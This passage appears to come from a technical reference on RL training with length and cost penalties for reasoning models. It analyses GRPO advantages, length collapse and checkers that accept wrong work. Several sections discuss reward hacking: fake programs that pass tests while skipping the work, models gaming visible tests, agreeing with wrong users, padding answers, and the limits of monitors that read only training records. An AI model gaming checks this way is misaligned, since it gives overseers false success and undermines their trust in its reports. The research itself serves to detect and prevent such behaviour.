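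DRPO calls this the root cause of accuracy loss in efficiency training, but the arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion, that the reward undervalues the correct answer here and GRPO follows the reward. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward doesn't change the average direction of training, because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so an equal push on every output has no net effect. A negative advantage means only that an attempt scored below average under the chosen reward. If a model produced just these six outputs equally often, dropping the third, which is correct, would raise its average reward from 0.255 to 0.266 and lower its accuracy from 50% to 40%.

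The example also depends on an extreme weight. Its rewards imply λ = 1, and the advantage's sign flips only when λ exceeds about 0.9. DRPO's experiments with Arora and Zanette's rule used weights no higher than 0.4. Another DRPO example uses 0.4 and has eight correct attempts out of ten. Only the longest correct attempt, at 6,400 tokens, has a negative advantage, of −0.02. Dropping it would lower accuracy from 80% to 78%. At moderate weights, flips occur mainly where most other attempts are also correct, so each flip has little effect on accuracy. The sign may still matter in practice, since a real update uses few attempts and also changes the model's behaviour on other prompts.

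Some reference lengths give many more correct attempts negative advantages. HAPO, another method in the DRPO comparison, measures attempts against the shortest correct answer so far. In the ten-attempt example, with HAPO's weight at 1, six of the eight correct attempts have negative advantages.

In the GR3 paper, Li and colleagues argue that some correct attempts will inevitably get a negative advantage, however small the penalty. This is strictly true when every attempt is correct and the lengths differ, because the lowest reward must then be below the mean. If one of 16 attempts fails and α = 0.33, a correct attempt gets a negative advantage only once it is about 27% longer than average. If half fail, it would have to be about five times the average length. Li and colleagues therefore protect only typical successes, by choosing the largest α for which a top-scoring attempt of average length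 almost always keeps a non-negative advantage.

### Wrong attempts in the baseline

Peng and colleagues object to the same formula for a different reason, which they call the dilution of the length baseline. A fair comparison would set a correct attempt's length ℓ_i against ℓ̄_C, the average for correct attempts. The formula uses p·ℓ̄_C instead, which is smaller because wrong attempts add no length penalty to the mean.

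Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, with lengths of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the length penalty is 0.0001 per token. Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, and the cohort mean is 0.175. The correct attempts average 3,000 tokens, but the diluted baseline is a quarter of that, 750 tokens, so even the shorter attempt counts as 1,250 tokens too long.

| Attempt | Diluted baseline (750) | Correct-only baseline (3,000) |
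|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +0.625 | +0.85 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | +0.425 | +0.65 |
| Wrong (six attempts) | −0.175 | −0.25 |

Dilution narrows the average gap between correct and incorrect attempts from 1.0 to 0.7, but the shorter correct attempt still leads the longer one by 0.2 in both columns. Peng and colleagues describe dilution in one place as exaggerating the length penalty and in another as weakening the efficiency signal. The formula supports the first description only in the sense that being correct is worth less. It doesn't support the second, because dilution doesn't change the comparison between two correct attempts.

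Standard GRPO also undoes most of the narrowing because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as the gap between right and wrong attempts shrinks. After the division, the average gap in this example is 2.28, compared with 2.31 when length has no effect on the reward. Dilution is therefore mainly a concern for methods that skip the division.

### Cohorts with no correct attempt

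Under a hard gate, a cohort with no correct attempts produces no training signal. If wrong attempts carry a length term, only length separates them, and GRPO's normalization again cancels the term's weight. In the earlier Kimi k1.5 example, four failures had length terms of 0, 0, −0.25 and −0.5, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. A lone success among four attempts has an advantage of +1.73, so the training signal to fail briefly can be nearly as strong as the signal to succeed.

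Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, blame all-wrong cohorts for length collapse in their training runs. Their proposed method, ACOER, gives a length bonus only to correct attempts. They calculate that 2.8% of cohorts are all wrong when accuracy is 20% and each cohort has 16 attempts. The share is higher on harder prompts, at about 19% when accuracy is 10% and 72% when it is 2%. The effect is small in a mixed cohort. With a weight of 0.01 on wrong attempts and a standard deviation of 0.4, even a length difference equal to the whole token limit changes the advantage by only 0.025.

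Their explanation goes further, claiming that the advantage diverges to infinity as the lengths in an all-wrong cohort converge. That can't happen. Let d be one attempt's distance from the cohort's mean reward. The other G − 1 distances must add up to −d, and their squares have the smallest possible sum when all are equal to −d/(G − 1). The variance is therefore at least d²/(G − 1), which gives

|A_i| = |d| / (standard deviation) ≤ √(G − 1)

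For 16 attempts, the advantage cannot exceed 3.87 in size, however close the lengths are. For two attempts of different lengths, it is exactly 1 in size, which the paper states in its proposition before claiming that the advantage diverges. The proof writes the advantage as the difference in length divided by twice the standard deviation. With two attempts, the difference is always twice the standard deviation, so both shrink together, but the proof keeps the difference fixed while the standard deviation shrinks.

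Each token has a larger effect when the attempts are closer in length. Lengths of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 give the same advantages, ±1.34 and ±0.45, as lengths 100 tokens apart, so one extra token changes the advantage by 0.89 instead of 0.009. The push towards brevity therefore doesn't weaken as the attempts become alike, and an accidental difference of a few words can affect the advantage as much as a wasted page. Over many rounds, this could shorten answers well beyond any useful point, even if no single advantage is large. The argument also applies to cohorts in which every attempt is correct, so it is consistent with Lee and colleagues' observation that a length bonus given only to correct answers can also end in collapse.

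A mismatch between the printed reward and the analysis also weakens the paper's account. In the runs that varied β, the weight on wrong attempts, the printed reward for a wrong attempt is −β(1 − ℓ/L), which increases with length and so favors longer failures. The analysis assumes a reward of −βℓ, which favors shorter ones. The mechanism fits the baseline with a uniform length penalty, but it can't explain the other runs if their code matched the printed formula.

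A penalty with a threshold helps because its pressure stops once every attempt falls on the same side. Lee and colleagues argue that such penalties are safe because their slope is zero almost everywhere, but GRPO uses only the reward's values, not its slope. Two failures on opposite sides of a threshold therefore have advantages of +1 and −1, just as they would under a smooth penalty.

### A penalty that sums to zero

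Ning and colleagues centred their penalty so that it averages zero over the correct attempts in each cohort. Shorter correct attempts gain exactly what longer ones lose, so, as they correctly reasoned, the model can raise the cohort's total reward only by becoming more accurate. But training reinforces each attempt according to its own advantage, so a strategy can still spread by shifting reward from other attempts to its own.

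The ordinary prompt from earlier shows how. Careful work is right 80% of the time and a quick guess 50%. In a large cohort split evenly between the two, 40% of all attempts are careful and correct, and 25% are guesses that happen to be correct. With Ning and colleagues' formula, which divides by the range of lengths, the penalty costs each careful success 0.385λ and gives each lucky guess 0.615λ. The average rewards are

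careful: 0.8 × (1 − 0.385λ) = 0.8 − 0.308λ

guess: 0.5 × (1 + 0.615λ) = 0.5 + 0.308λ

The two length effects cancel, as intended, but guessing still earns more than careful work when λ exceeds about 0.49. At λ = 0.7, guessing earns an average reward of 0.72 and careful work earns 0.58, so training makes guessing more common.

The threshold also changes with the mixture, because it is 0.75 times the cohort's overall accuracy. It falls from 0.6 when nearly all attempts are careful to 0.375 when nearly all are guesses, so each step towards guessing makes the next one easier. At λ = 0.7 guessing has the advantage at every mixture, and the model ends up guessing every time. The length effects then average zero, and training has lowered the mean total reward, which was meant to protect accuracy, from 0.8 to 0.5.

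A fixed gated reward can't do this if training raises its average. The bound derived for the hard gate, which limits the loss of accuracy to a fraction λ, assumes that an attempt's reward depends only on that attempt. A cohort-relative reward also depends on the other attempts in the cohort, so the bound doesn't apply. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their centred penalty could still lower accuracy by shortening reasoning, which is why they added the reward for longer reasoning in cohorts with failures.

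### What the repairs change

The proposed repairs change different steps of the calculation. One compares length only with the mean of correct attempts, so failures no longer affect the comparison. Suppose a cohort has two correct attempts of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and six failures of 16,000 tokens each. GR3's whole-cohort mean is 12,750 tokens, so both correct attempts are well below the mean and their multipliers differ by only 0.045. Using the mean of the two correct attempts would raise the difference to 0.125. Weaker pressure to shorten answers may be desirable on such a hard prompt, but with the whole-cohort mean, that pressure depends on how long the failures happen to be.

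Multiplying the length term by the pass rate provides that protection by design, because the term then has little weight when few attempts succeed and full weight when all do. This works only if no later step cancels the factor. ALP, a method in the DRPO comparison, applies a length penalty to every attempt and multiplies it by the pass rate, or by a small positive minimum if the pass rate is lower. When every attempt in a cohort is wrong, that minimum multiplies all their penalties equally, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it and restores the full pressure to make wrong attempts shorter.

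Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation and uses A_i = R_i − mean. The weight λ therefore affects the size of the advantages again. In the all-correct cohort of 1,000 to 1,300 tokens, with a limit of 10,000, λ = 0.3 gives advantages of ±0.0045 and ±0.0015, and λ = 0.003 gives values a hundred times smaller. The signs stay the same, so correct attempts can still have negative advantages, and the narrowing from dilution returns in full. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each attempt's update by its token count. That division gives each token in a long failed attempt a smaller negative update than in a short one, a length bias unrelated to the cost term.

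Peng and colleagues' method, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), combines a correct-only yardstick with pass-rate scaling and calculates two separate advantages:

A_i = A_i(accuracy) − β·A_i(length)

The accuracy part is the attempt's 0/1 score minus the average score of the other attempts. For one of n correct attempts in a cohort of N, the length part is

A_i(length) = (n/N) × (q_i − average q of the other correct attempts)

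where q is the sigmoid of the standardised length. Wrong attempts have a length part of zero, and DDCA doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two correct attempts of eight and β = 0.2, the shorter success has an advantage of 0.88, the longer one 0.83 and each failure −0.29. The length parts add up to zero over the correct attempts, so length no longer narrows the average gap between right and wrong.

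DDCA still standardises the lengths. When exactly two attempts are correct, their standardised lengths are −1 and +1, whether the original lengths differ by one token or 2,000.

DRPO, short for Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization, replaces the advantage with weights. It raises the average log-probability per token of correct attempts and lowers that of wrong ones. A correct attempt's weight is

w_i = exp[(1 − ℓ_i/C)/λ] / (mean of the same quantity over the correct attempts)

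where C is the maximum length. Here a smaller λ means stronger pressure to be brief. With C = 8,000, the correct attempts of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens have weights of 1.21, 1.06 and 0.73 at λ = 0.5, and 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15 at λ = 0.1. None can be negative.

| Method | Weight matters when all are correct? | Can a correct attempt get a negative signal? | Does length narrow the right–wrong gap? |
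|---|---|---|---|
| Gated reward, GRPO | No | Yes | Barely |
| Gated reward, Dr. GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DDCA | Yes | Yes, at high pass rates | No |
| DRPO | Yes | No | No |

All four methods ignore length when every attempt in a cohort is wrong. None of the properties in the table guarantees that accuracy is preserved, as the even mixture of careful work and guessing shows. In that example, guesses make up 71% of the wrong attempts, so DRPO directs about 71% of its downward pressure at guessing. At λ = 0.2, guesses also receive 91% of the upward pressure, because lucky guesses are so much shorter than careful solutions. The net effect favours guessing, even though every correct attempt has a positive weight. It stops favouring guessing when λ rises above about 0.4. Li and colleagues tested DRPO at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The example is extreme, since few real cohorts mix attempts that use 5%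 and 60% of the limit.

With DDCA, careful work keeps its lead on the same mixture until β reaches about 1.6, and Peng and colleagues tried no value above 0.5. Allowing negative advantages therefore does less harm in this case than letting the reward for brevity grow exponentially.

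## Theory: what happens when the checker accepts wrong work

The guarantees so far assume that every accepted attempt does the intended task. Real checkers accept some that don't, and a cost term makes those errors more dangerous. Under a correctness gate, the accepted attempt with the lowest cost earns the largest reward in its cohort. A fake attempt that skips the task usually has the lowest cost, so it earns that reward if the checker accepts it.

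With a 0/1 reward, wrong work that the checker accepts earns no more than correct work. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, restate a known result about training that maximizes reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the starting model. Under the best policy for that objective, each answer's probability is its starting probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. All accepted answers earn the same reward and so get the same multiplier, which means that wrong answers keep their original share of the accepted answers.

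Their analysis covers only 0/1 rewards, but the formula holds for any reward, and a penalty on token use gives accepted answers different multipliers. Under the hard gate with λ = 0.3, a careful answer that uses 0.6 of the token limit gets a reward of 0.82, and a fake that uses 0.05 gets 0.985. With β = 0.05, the fake's multiplier is e^(0.165/0.05) ≈ 27 times the careful answer's. Fakes that started as 1% of accepted answers would end as about 21%.

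### One false acceptance in a cohort of eight

Rewards for speed can create much larger gaps, because a speed-up has no natural upper limit. Suppose a model writes eight programs and each accepted program earns its speed-up as its reward. Three correct programs run 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 times as fast as the original. A fourth skips the work but passes the tests and runs 10 times as fast. The other four fail the tests and earn 0. The mean reward is 1.7 and the standard deviation is about 3.19. The table gives the GRPO advantages under this rule and three alternatives.

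| Program | Speed reward, fake rejected | 0/1 reward, fake accepted | Speed reward, fake accepted | Speed reward capped at 2, fake accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 1.1 times | +1.11 | +1.00 | −0.19 | +0.54 |
| Honest, 1.2 times | +1.29 | +1.00 | −0.16 | +0.67 |
| Honest, 1.3 times | +1.46 | +1.00 | −0.13 | +0.81 |
| Fake, 10 times | −0.77 | +1.00 | +2.60 | +1.75 |
| Each failure | −0.77 | −1.00 | −0.53 | −0.94 |

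Accepting one fake program lowers the best correct program from +1.46 to −0.13. Training then makes all three correct programs less likely and reinforces only the fake. The 0/1 reward also reinforces the fake, but it reinforces the correct programs just as much.

Making the fake even faster barely raises its advantage, because no advantage in a cohort of eight can exceed √7, or about 2.65. But it shrinks the gap in advantage between honest programs and failures. When the checker rejects the fake, the best honest program's advantage is 2.23 higher than a failure's. Accepting a fake with a 10× speedup cuts that gap to 0.41, and accepting one with a 100× speedup cuts it to 0.04, which leaves almost no signal for writing a correct program.

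Capping the speed reward at 2 restores much of that signal, and any cap below 5.2 keeps all three honest programs above the cohort mean. But the fake still scores highest, because a cap can't rank a slower program above a faster one. Lowering the cap to 1.3 would make the fake tie with the best honest program, but it would also remove any reason to make an honest program faster than that.

A cap also raises the pass rate a fake needs to be worth trying. If the four failures were honest attempts too, honest work earns 3.6/7, or about 0.51 per attempt. Without a cap, a fake with a reward of 10 beats that average if it passes more than about 5% of the time. With a cap of 2, it must pass more than about 26% of the time, and with a 0/1 reward, more than about 43%, which is the honest pass rate. Capping therefore limits the damage and lets a developer use a weaker checker, but it doesn't remove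 the incentive to fake.

### Fakes as the standard for honest work

Under cohort-relative cost rewards, a fake that the checker accepts can also change the scores of correct attempts. If three correct attempts use 4,000, 4,500 and 5,000 tokens, their length terms under the Kimi k1.5 rule are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. If the checker also accepts a 200-token fake, the fake gets +0.5 and the other terms become −0.29, −0.40 and −0.50. The shortest correct attempt now gets a penalty instead of the best score, and the gap between the shortest and longest correct attempts shrinks from 1.0 to 0.21.

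HAPO compares each attempt with the shortest correct answer found so far. If the checker accepts a short wrong answer, HAPO could keep it as the standard for the rest of training. Multiplying the length term by the pass rate doesn't help either, because false acceptances raise the pass rate, so the pressure towards brevity grows as they become more common.

When the checker accepts the whole cohort, lowering λ does not protect against fakes, because λ cancels when GRPO normalizes the rewards. If three careful attempts each use 0.6 of the token limit and a fake uses 0.05, the fake gets an advantage of +1.73 and each careful attempt gets −0.58.

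### When correctness falls while reward rises

Whether fakes take over depends on more than a single update. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses the whole course of training under an imperfect checker. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training this reference describes. The paper divides attempts into correct ones, hacks (its term for wrong attempts that the checker accepts) and rejected ones. Let p be the share of all attempts that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted attempts that are hacks. The reward is p, and true correctness is p(1 − q).

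Their first proposition says that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training exactly when, at some moment,

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted work shifts towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more attempts. For example, if p rises from 70% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 45%, the reward goes up by ten points but correctness drops from 49% to 44%.

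A second proposition gives the direction of q. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the average gradient of log-probability over correct, hacked and rejected attempts, meaning the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly make each group more likely. The hacked share grows whenever

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct attempts over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so an increase in hacks can lead to further increases.

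The simplest case in the paper has one prompt and three possible answers: a correct one, a hack (a wrong answer the checker accepts) and a wrong answer the checker rejects. Each answer has its own parameter. In this case, the hack becomes more common only if it is already more common than the correct answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, the hack 30% and the rejected answer 10%. With a 0/1 reward, the hack becomes less common and the correct answer becomes more common.

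The paper has no cost term, but adding one to this case takes only a line of algebra. If J is the average reward, the log of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at the rate

p_H(r_H − J) − p_G(r_G − J)

where p_G and p_H are the probabilities of the correct answer and the hack, and r_G and r_H are their rewards. With equal rewards of 1 the rate is −0.03. With the gated rewards of 0.82 for the correct answer and 0.985 for the hack, it is +0.04, so the hack now gains ground, and correctness begins to fall. When the checker rejects 10% of answers, the hack needs about a fifth of the accepted answers to start growing, instead of half. If the checker rejects nothing, a hack of any frequency grows.

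Real models share parameters between answers, so starting frequency isn't the only thing that matters. Moya and colleagues tested this with a small simulated policy that chose among answers with random numerical features. At the start, the checker accepted two-thirds of the policy's answers. When hacks made up half of those, correctness fell throughout training; at 30% it rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept rising. But at the same 30%, changing only the features of the rejected answers could make correctness fall sooner or prevent the fall over the period tested. A developer therefore can't find a safe level of false acceptance by counting errors before training.

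### Why the error rate is a poor guide

Some theory does make the error rate decisive. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a number called J (unrelated to the average reward above), which is the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. If J is positive, errors mostly slow learning down, and if it is zero or negative, more training won't help. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) offers some support. It found that weak but informative test suites did not amplify false acceptances during training, although close to half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs. The study compared test suites, so it doesn't show what adding a reward for speed would do.

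J can be misleading under such a reward. A checker that accepts every correct program and 15% of fakes has a high J of 0.85. But in the eight-program example, a fake that earns 10 when accepted would average 1.5 under that checker, more than the roughly 1.2 that a program certain to be correct would earn.

The harm from a checker's errors also depends on whether the model can learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted answers containing a chosen word. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for normal training. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm, because it added too little reward. The damage depended on the trigger's extra reward multiplied by how often the model initially used it. A reward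 term for efficiency increases the extra reward for any trick that saves work, so it could make an unreliable trick worth learning.

The shortest way to exploit a faulty checker is to write nothing. Gupta and Joshi also report runs against a language-model judge in which 5 of 10 collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty outputs. Those collapses occurred without any reward for brevity, and a gated length term would have given an accepted empty output the highest possible score.

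A model can also use the same empty output on every prompt, which can help the error spread. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. They kept the error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted error, the share fell to 2.5%, because the checker rejected that answer on other problems and the resulting updates made it less likely through shared parameters. When all 64 shared one error, the share ended at 16% on average, with wide variation between runs. At three times the learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average. A fix to the checker should therefore start with errors that the model can repeat across many prompts. In the same experiments, two fixes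 that removed the same number of errors differed by up to 38 points in final accuracy.

### What the training record cannot settle

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee spotting false acceptances during training from the checker's verdicts alone. Two worlds could have the same checker and the same model but differ in which accepted answers are correct. In one, answers of type A are correct and those of type B are hacks, and in the other the roles are reversed. Training uses only the verdicts, so it produces the same attempts, rewards and updates in both worlds. Any monitor that reads only this record gives the same labels in both, so its labels are wrong in at least one.

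The same swap shows that no repair is guaranteed to work. The paper defines selective control as making hacks less likely without making correct attempts less likely. An adjustment that achieves this in the first world makes correct attempts less likely in the second. Adding a cost term doesn't help, because an attempt has the same length and running time in both worlds.

The result still holds when training penalises drift from the starting model, though the penalty limits how far the model can move. If the checker accepts two-thirds of attempts at the start and the penalty weight β is 1, the probability of hacks can change by up to about 41 percentage points under the paper's bound. At β = 0.1 the bound exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't limit the change at all.

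These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible meaning of "correct". Knowledge of the task can rule out some of those meanings. A cap on speed rewards, for example, reflects a belief that legitimate speedups seldom exceed, say, a factor of two.

### Correcting the reward with audits

Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, which reveal whether an accepted attempt is correct. Their method adds a term to each update that makes the audited hacks less likely. Because correct attempts share parameters with hacks, this term could make both less likely. The method therefore removes the part of the term that would change the overall acceptance rate. If acceptance keeps growing at its usual rate while hacks decline, correct attempts must be making up the difference.

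The theorem guarantees selective control at any moment when this push outweighs the reward's own pressure towards hacks. It also bounds the hacked share over time:

q(t) ≤ e^(−kt)·q(0) + (D/4k)(1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the strength of the correction and D is an upper limit on the pressure from the reward. The first term fades, but the second allows hacks to persist at a share of up to D/4k.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The audits must cover every hack that the model has any chance of producing, and the correction must stay strong throughout. The analysis also assumes a fixed checker that never rejects correct work, a fixed set of prompts, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The reward is 0 or 1, so the theorem doesn't cover a cost term. A cost term that rewards hacks more than correct work would strengthen the push towards hacking, and the audits would have to counter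 that too.

Moya and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions in an experiment with Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the checker tested only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning but the right last pair, so copying the hint passed. They first trained the model on examples of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with five random seeds.

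| Test result | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted attempts audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted attempts audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The quarter-audit runs needed 72 audits on average, against 293 with full auditing. Without the step that protects the acceptance rate, final correctness was similar (98.4% with full auditing), so that step mainly made learning faster. The researchers taught the model to copy the hint, so the result shows how completely a 0/1 reward can turn a model towards a hack it already uses, but not how often hacks arise unprompted. Their audits were also free of errors, which is hard to achieve for real programs.

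The paper's method for estimating the correction works even if some accepted attempts are more likely to be audited than others, as long as each has a known, non-zero chance of being audited. If the reward includes a cost term, it would make sense to audit the accepted attempts with the lowest cost most often, since they have the most influence on training.

### Gates that use a detector's judgement

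When audits are expensive, a trained detector can estimate which high-scoring answers are genuine. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, built one for reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict human preferences. They trained a "Hacker" model to earn high scores while evading detection, and an "Auditor" to recognise its answers from the reward model's internal activations. They then froze the Auditor and trained a new model on

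gated reward = R × A^γ

where R is the original reward, A is the Auditor's estimate (from 0 to 1) that the answer is genuine, and γ sets the severity of the gate.

The experiments covered three kinds of exploitation on three language models: agreeing with users who are wrong, padding answers, and gaming visible tests in coding tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training raised the rate of test gaming from 3.8% to 56.9%, but only to 18.4% with the gate. The share of problems solved on hidden tests was 38.4% with the gate and 37.1% without it. Among high-scoring answers, genuine ones kept about 79–82% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%.

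That difference is large, but a reward for speed could still outweigh it. Beigi and colleagues didn't reward speed, so this calculation only applies their coding averages to the eight-program example. Honest programs keep 80.5% of their reward and the fake keeps 7.3%, so the fake's reward falls from 10 to 0.73, below all three honest programs. Its advantage is still +0.60 because the four failures pull the mean down to 0.45. A fake more than about 14 times as fast would again outscore the best honest program. Capping the speed reward at 2 before applying the gate lowers the fake's advantage to −0.51, while neither measure alone makes it negative.

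The Auditor's mistakes also don't show up in averages. On code, it misjudged 5–6% of each kind of answer, and a fake answer that it accepts as genuine keeps most of its reward.

The best values of γ were 2 for agreement and padding and 3 for code. Higher values reduced exploitation further but also increasingly suppressed genuine answers. Under the formula, a genuine answer with A = 0.89, the average in the tests, keeps 79% of its reward at γ = 2 but only 31% at γ = 10. At γ = 10, the reward depends more on how genuine an answer looks to the Auditor than on how good it is, because a high γ amplifies small differences in the Auditor's confidence. An answer with A = 0.95 then keeps 5.6 times as much as one with A = 0.80, compared with 1.4 times at γ = 2.

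The Auditor doesn't contradict the limits that Moya and colleagues proved, because its training used outside information. Beigi and colleagues checked its examples of genuine answers against measures of true task quality. Its knowledge is also fairly specific to the exploits it was trained on. In a transfer test, ordinary training gave a gaming rate of 61.3%. An Auditor trained on coding exploits cut this to 19.6%, but one trained on agreement with users cut it only to 48.2%. Detecting a new way of saving work might therefore require new training examples. The Auditor also reads internal activations, which a test suite doesn't have, so using this method with a test suite would require a separate model to judge each program.

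## Controlled experiments that add or remove the correctness gate

In theory, a correctness gate removes the specific incentive to produce short failures when few or no attempts in a cohort succeed. Researchers test this by training the same model with and without the gate, keeping everything else fixed. The ACOER study by Lee and colleagues has the most detailed comparison for a length term, but its results support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw.

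### Length terms on wrong answers

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 1,200 steps, with 16 attempts per problem and a limit L of 8,192 tokens. All the runs compared here paid the same bonus for short correct answers and differed only in β, the weight on the length of wrong ones:

R = c + 0.3·c·(1 − ℓ/L) − β·(1 − c)·(1 − ℓ/L)

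With β = 0 this is a hard gate in its bonus form, equivalent to a penalty weight of about 0.23. The other runs set β to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Every reward also included one point for correct formatting.

Lee and colleagues called a run collapsed when mean reasoning length fell below a threshold (500 tokens on MATH-500, the main test) and accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and mean tokens per answer. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens per answer.

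| Step | Gated, run 1 | Gated, run 2 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
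| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Every run with a non-zero β collapsed, and so did one of the two gated runs. By the end of training, the other gated run used 59% fewer tokens than the original model and had 84.4% accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a length term on wrong answers is the main cause of collapse, and that a gate is necessary but not sufficient to prevent it.

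Five runs are too few to establish this. If the gate made no difference and four of the five runs would have collapsed anyway, the survivor would be one of the two gated runs 40% of the time. The second gated run stayed within about 100 tokens of the β = 0.01 run at every check up to step 1,000, but by step 400 it was already 1,900 tokens shorter than the other gated run, which used the same reward. Chance differences between runs therefore mattered more here than a β of 0.01.

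### Which failures the penalty discouraged

The mechanism that Lee and colleagues propose requires a reward that favours short failures, but their printed formula penalises short failures more than long ones. At β = 0.10, a wrong answer of 800 tokens loses 0.09, while one of 8,000 tokens loses 0.002. They give the same formula in their appendix for all three non-zero weights.

The results fit the printed formula better than the proposed mechanism. If β penalises quick wrong answers, a larger β should delay the collapse. Lee and colleagues report that the collapse began at step 600 for β = 0.01, step 800 for 0.05 and step 1,000 for 0.10. Answers at step 400 were also longer with each increase in β. They say that a larger β generally shortens answers faster, and they attribute the timing to fluctuations early in training. That is possible, since three runs would fall in this order by chance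 one time in six.

If the code matched the printed formula, all three runs combined a bonus for short correct answers with an extra penalty for short wrong answers, so none of them tested a reward for short wrong answers. In that case, the penalty at most delayed the collapse. If the code instead rewarded short wrong answers, the runs did test removing the gate, but we would still need to explain why the strongest push towards brevity took the longest to cause a collapse.

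The appendix gives similar reasons to doubt the results for the published methods that Lee and colleagues compared. They report collapse in all eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and in one of the six others. (These counts add up to 14, although the paper describes 11 configurations.) Yet among the collapsed rewards with printed formulas, only GRPO+LP gives a shorter wrong answer a higher reward. It uses the additive reward c − 0.3ℓ/L and ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens.

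Another reward, GRPO-LEAD, gives e^(−ℓ/L) to a correct answer and −1 to a wrong one of any length. This is a hard gate, and it collapsed to 55.8%. A third, ReCut, gives a correct answer 1 divided by its length and a wrong answer the negative of that value, so the shortest wrong answers score lowest. It ended at 65.6%.

If the rewards matched their printed formulas, two of three runs with a gated, fixed-weight bonus collapsed, as did the only run with an ungated reward for brief failures. These results are good evidence that a fixed reward for brevity can ruin this model under GRPO, but weak evidence that the gate determines whether it does.

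### Why a gated run can collapse

Under the definition used here, the collapse of the second gated run was a training failure rather than reward hacking, because the proxy reward fell along with accuracy. At step 400 the model answered 87.8% of MATH-500 correctly, and each correct answer earned at least 1, ignoring the formatting point. At the end it answered 59.6% correctly, and each correct answer earned at most 1.3. If the training problems gave similar results, the average reward fell from at least 0.88 to at most 0.77, so any gain from shorter answers did not make up for the lost accuracy.

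A likely explanation is that GRPO cancels the 0.3 bonus weight whenever all 16 attempts are correct, which happens often for a model that solves most of its problems. Lee and colleagues also attribute the collapse under the gate to differences in length among correct answers.

The reward may also have had a loophole, because its length term counted only tokens in the marked reasoning section and not those in the final answer. Lee and colleagues report that about 200 steps before accuracy fell, more than half of the cohorts in collapsing runs had no spread in reward. In stable runs, the share stayed below 35%.

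When every attempt's reward includes a continuous length term, a cohort has no spread in reward only if all 16 attempts have the same verdict and exactly the same number of reasoning tokens. This happens most simply when they all leave the reasoning section empty. The model may therefore have moved its working into the final answer, where the length term did not count tokens. That would also explain how a run averaging about 1,600 total tokens could meet a definition of collapse that requires fewer than 500 reasoning tokens. This explanation is a guess because the published tables give only total tokens, but a developer can still use the share of cohorts with no spread as an early warning.

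### A gate with adjustable pressure

ACOER keeps the gate and adds two controls intended to prevent this second kind of collapse. A correct answer earns

R = 1 + α_t·g(ℓ/B_t), with g(x) = log(1 + 5(1 − x)) / log 6

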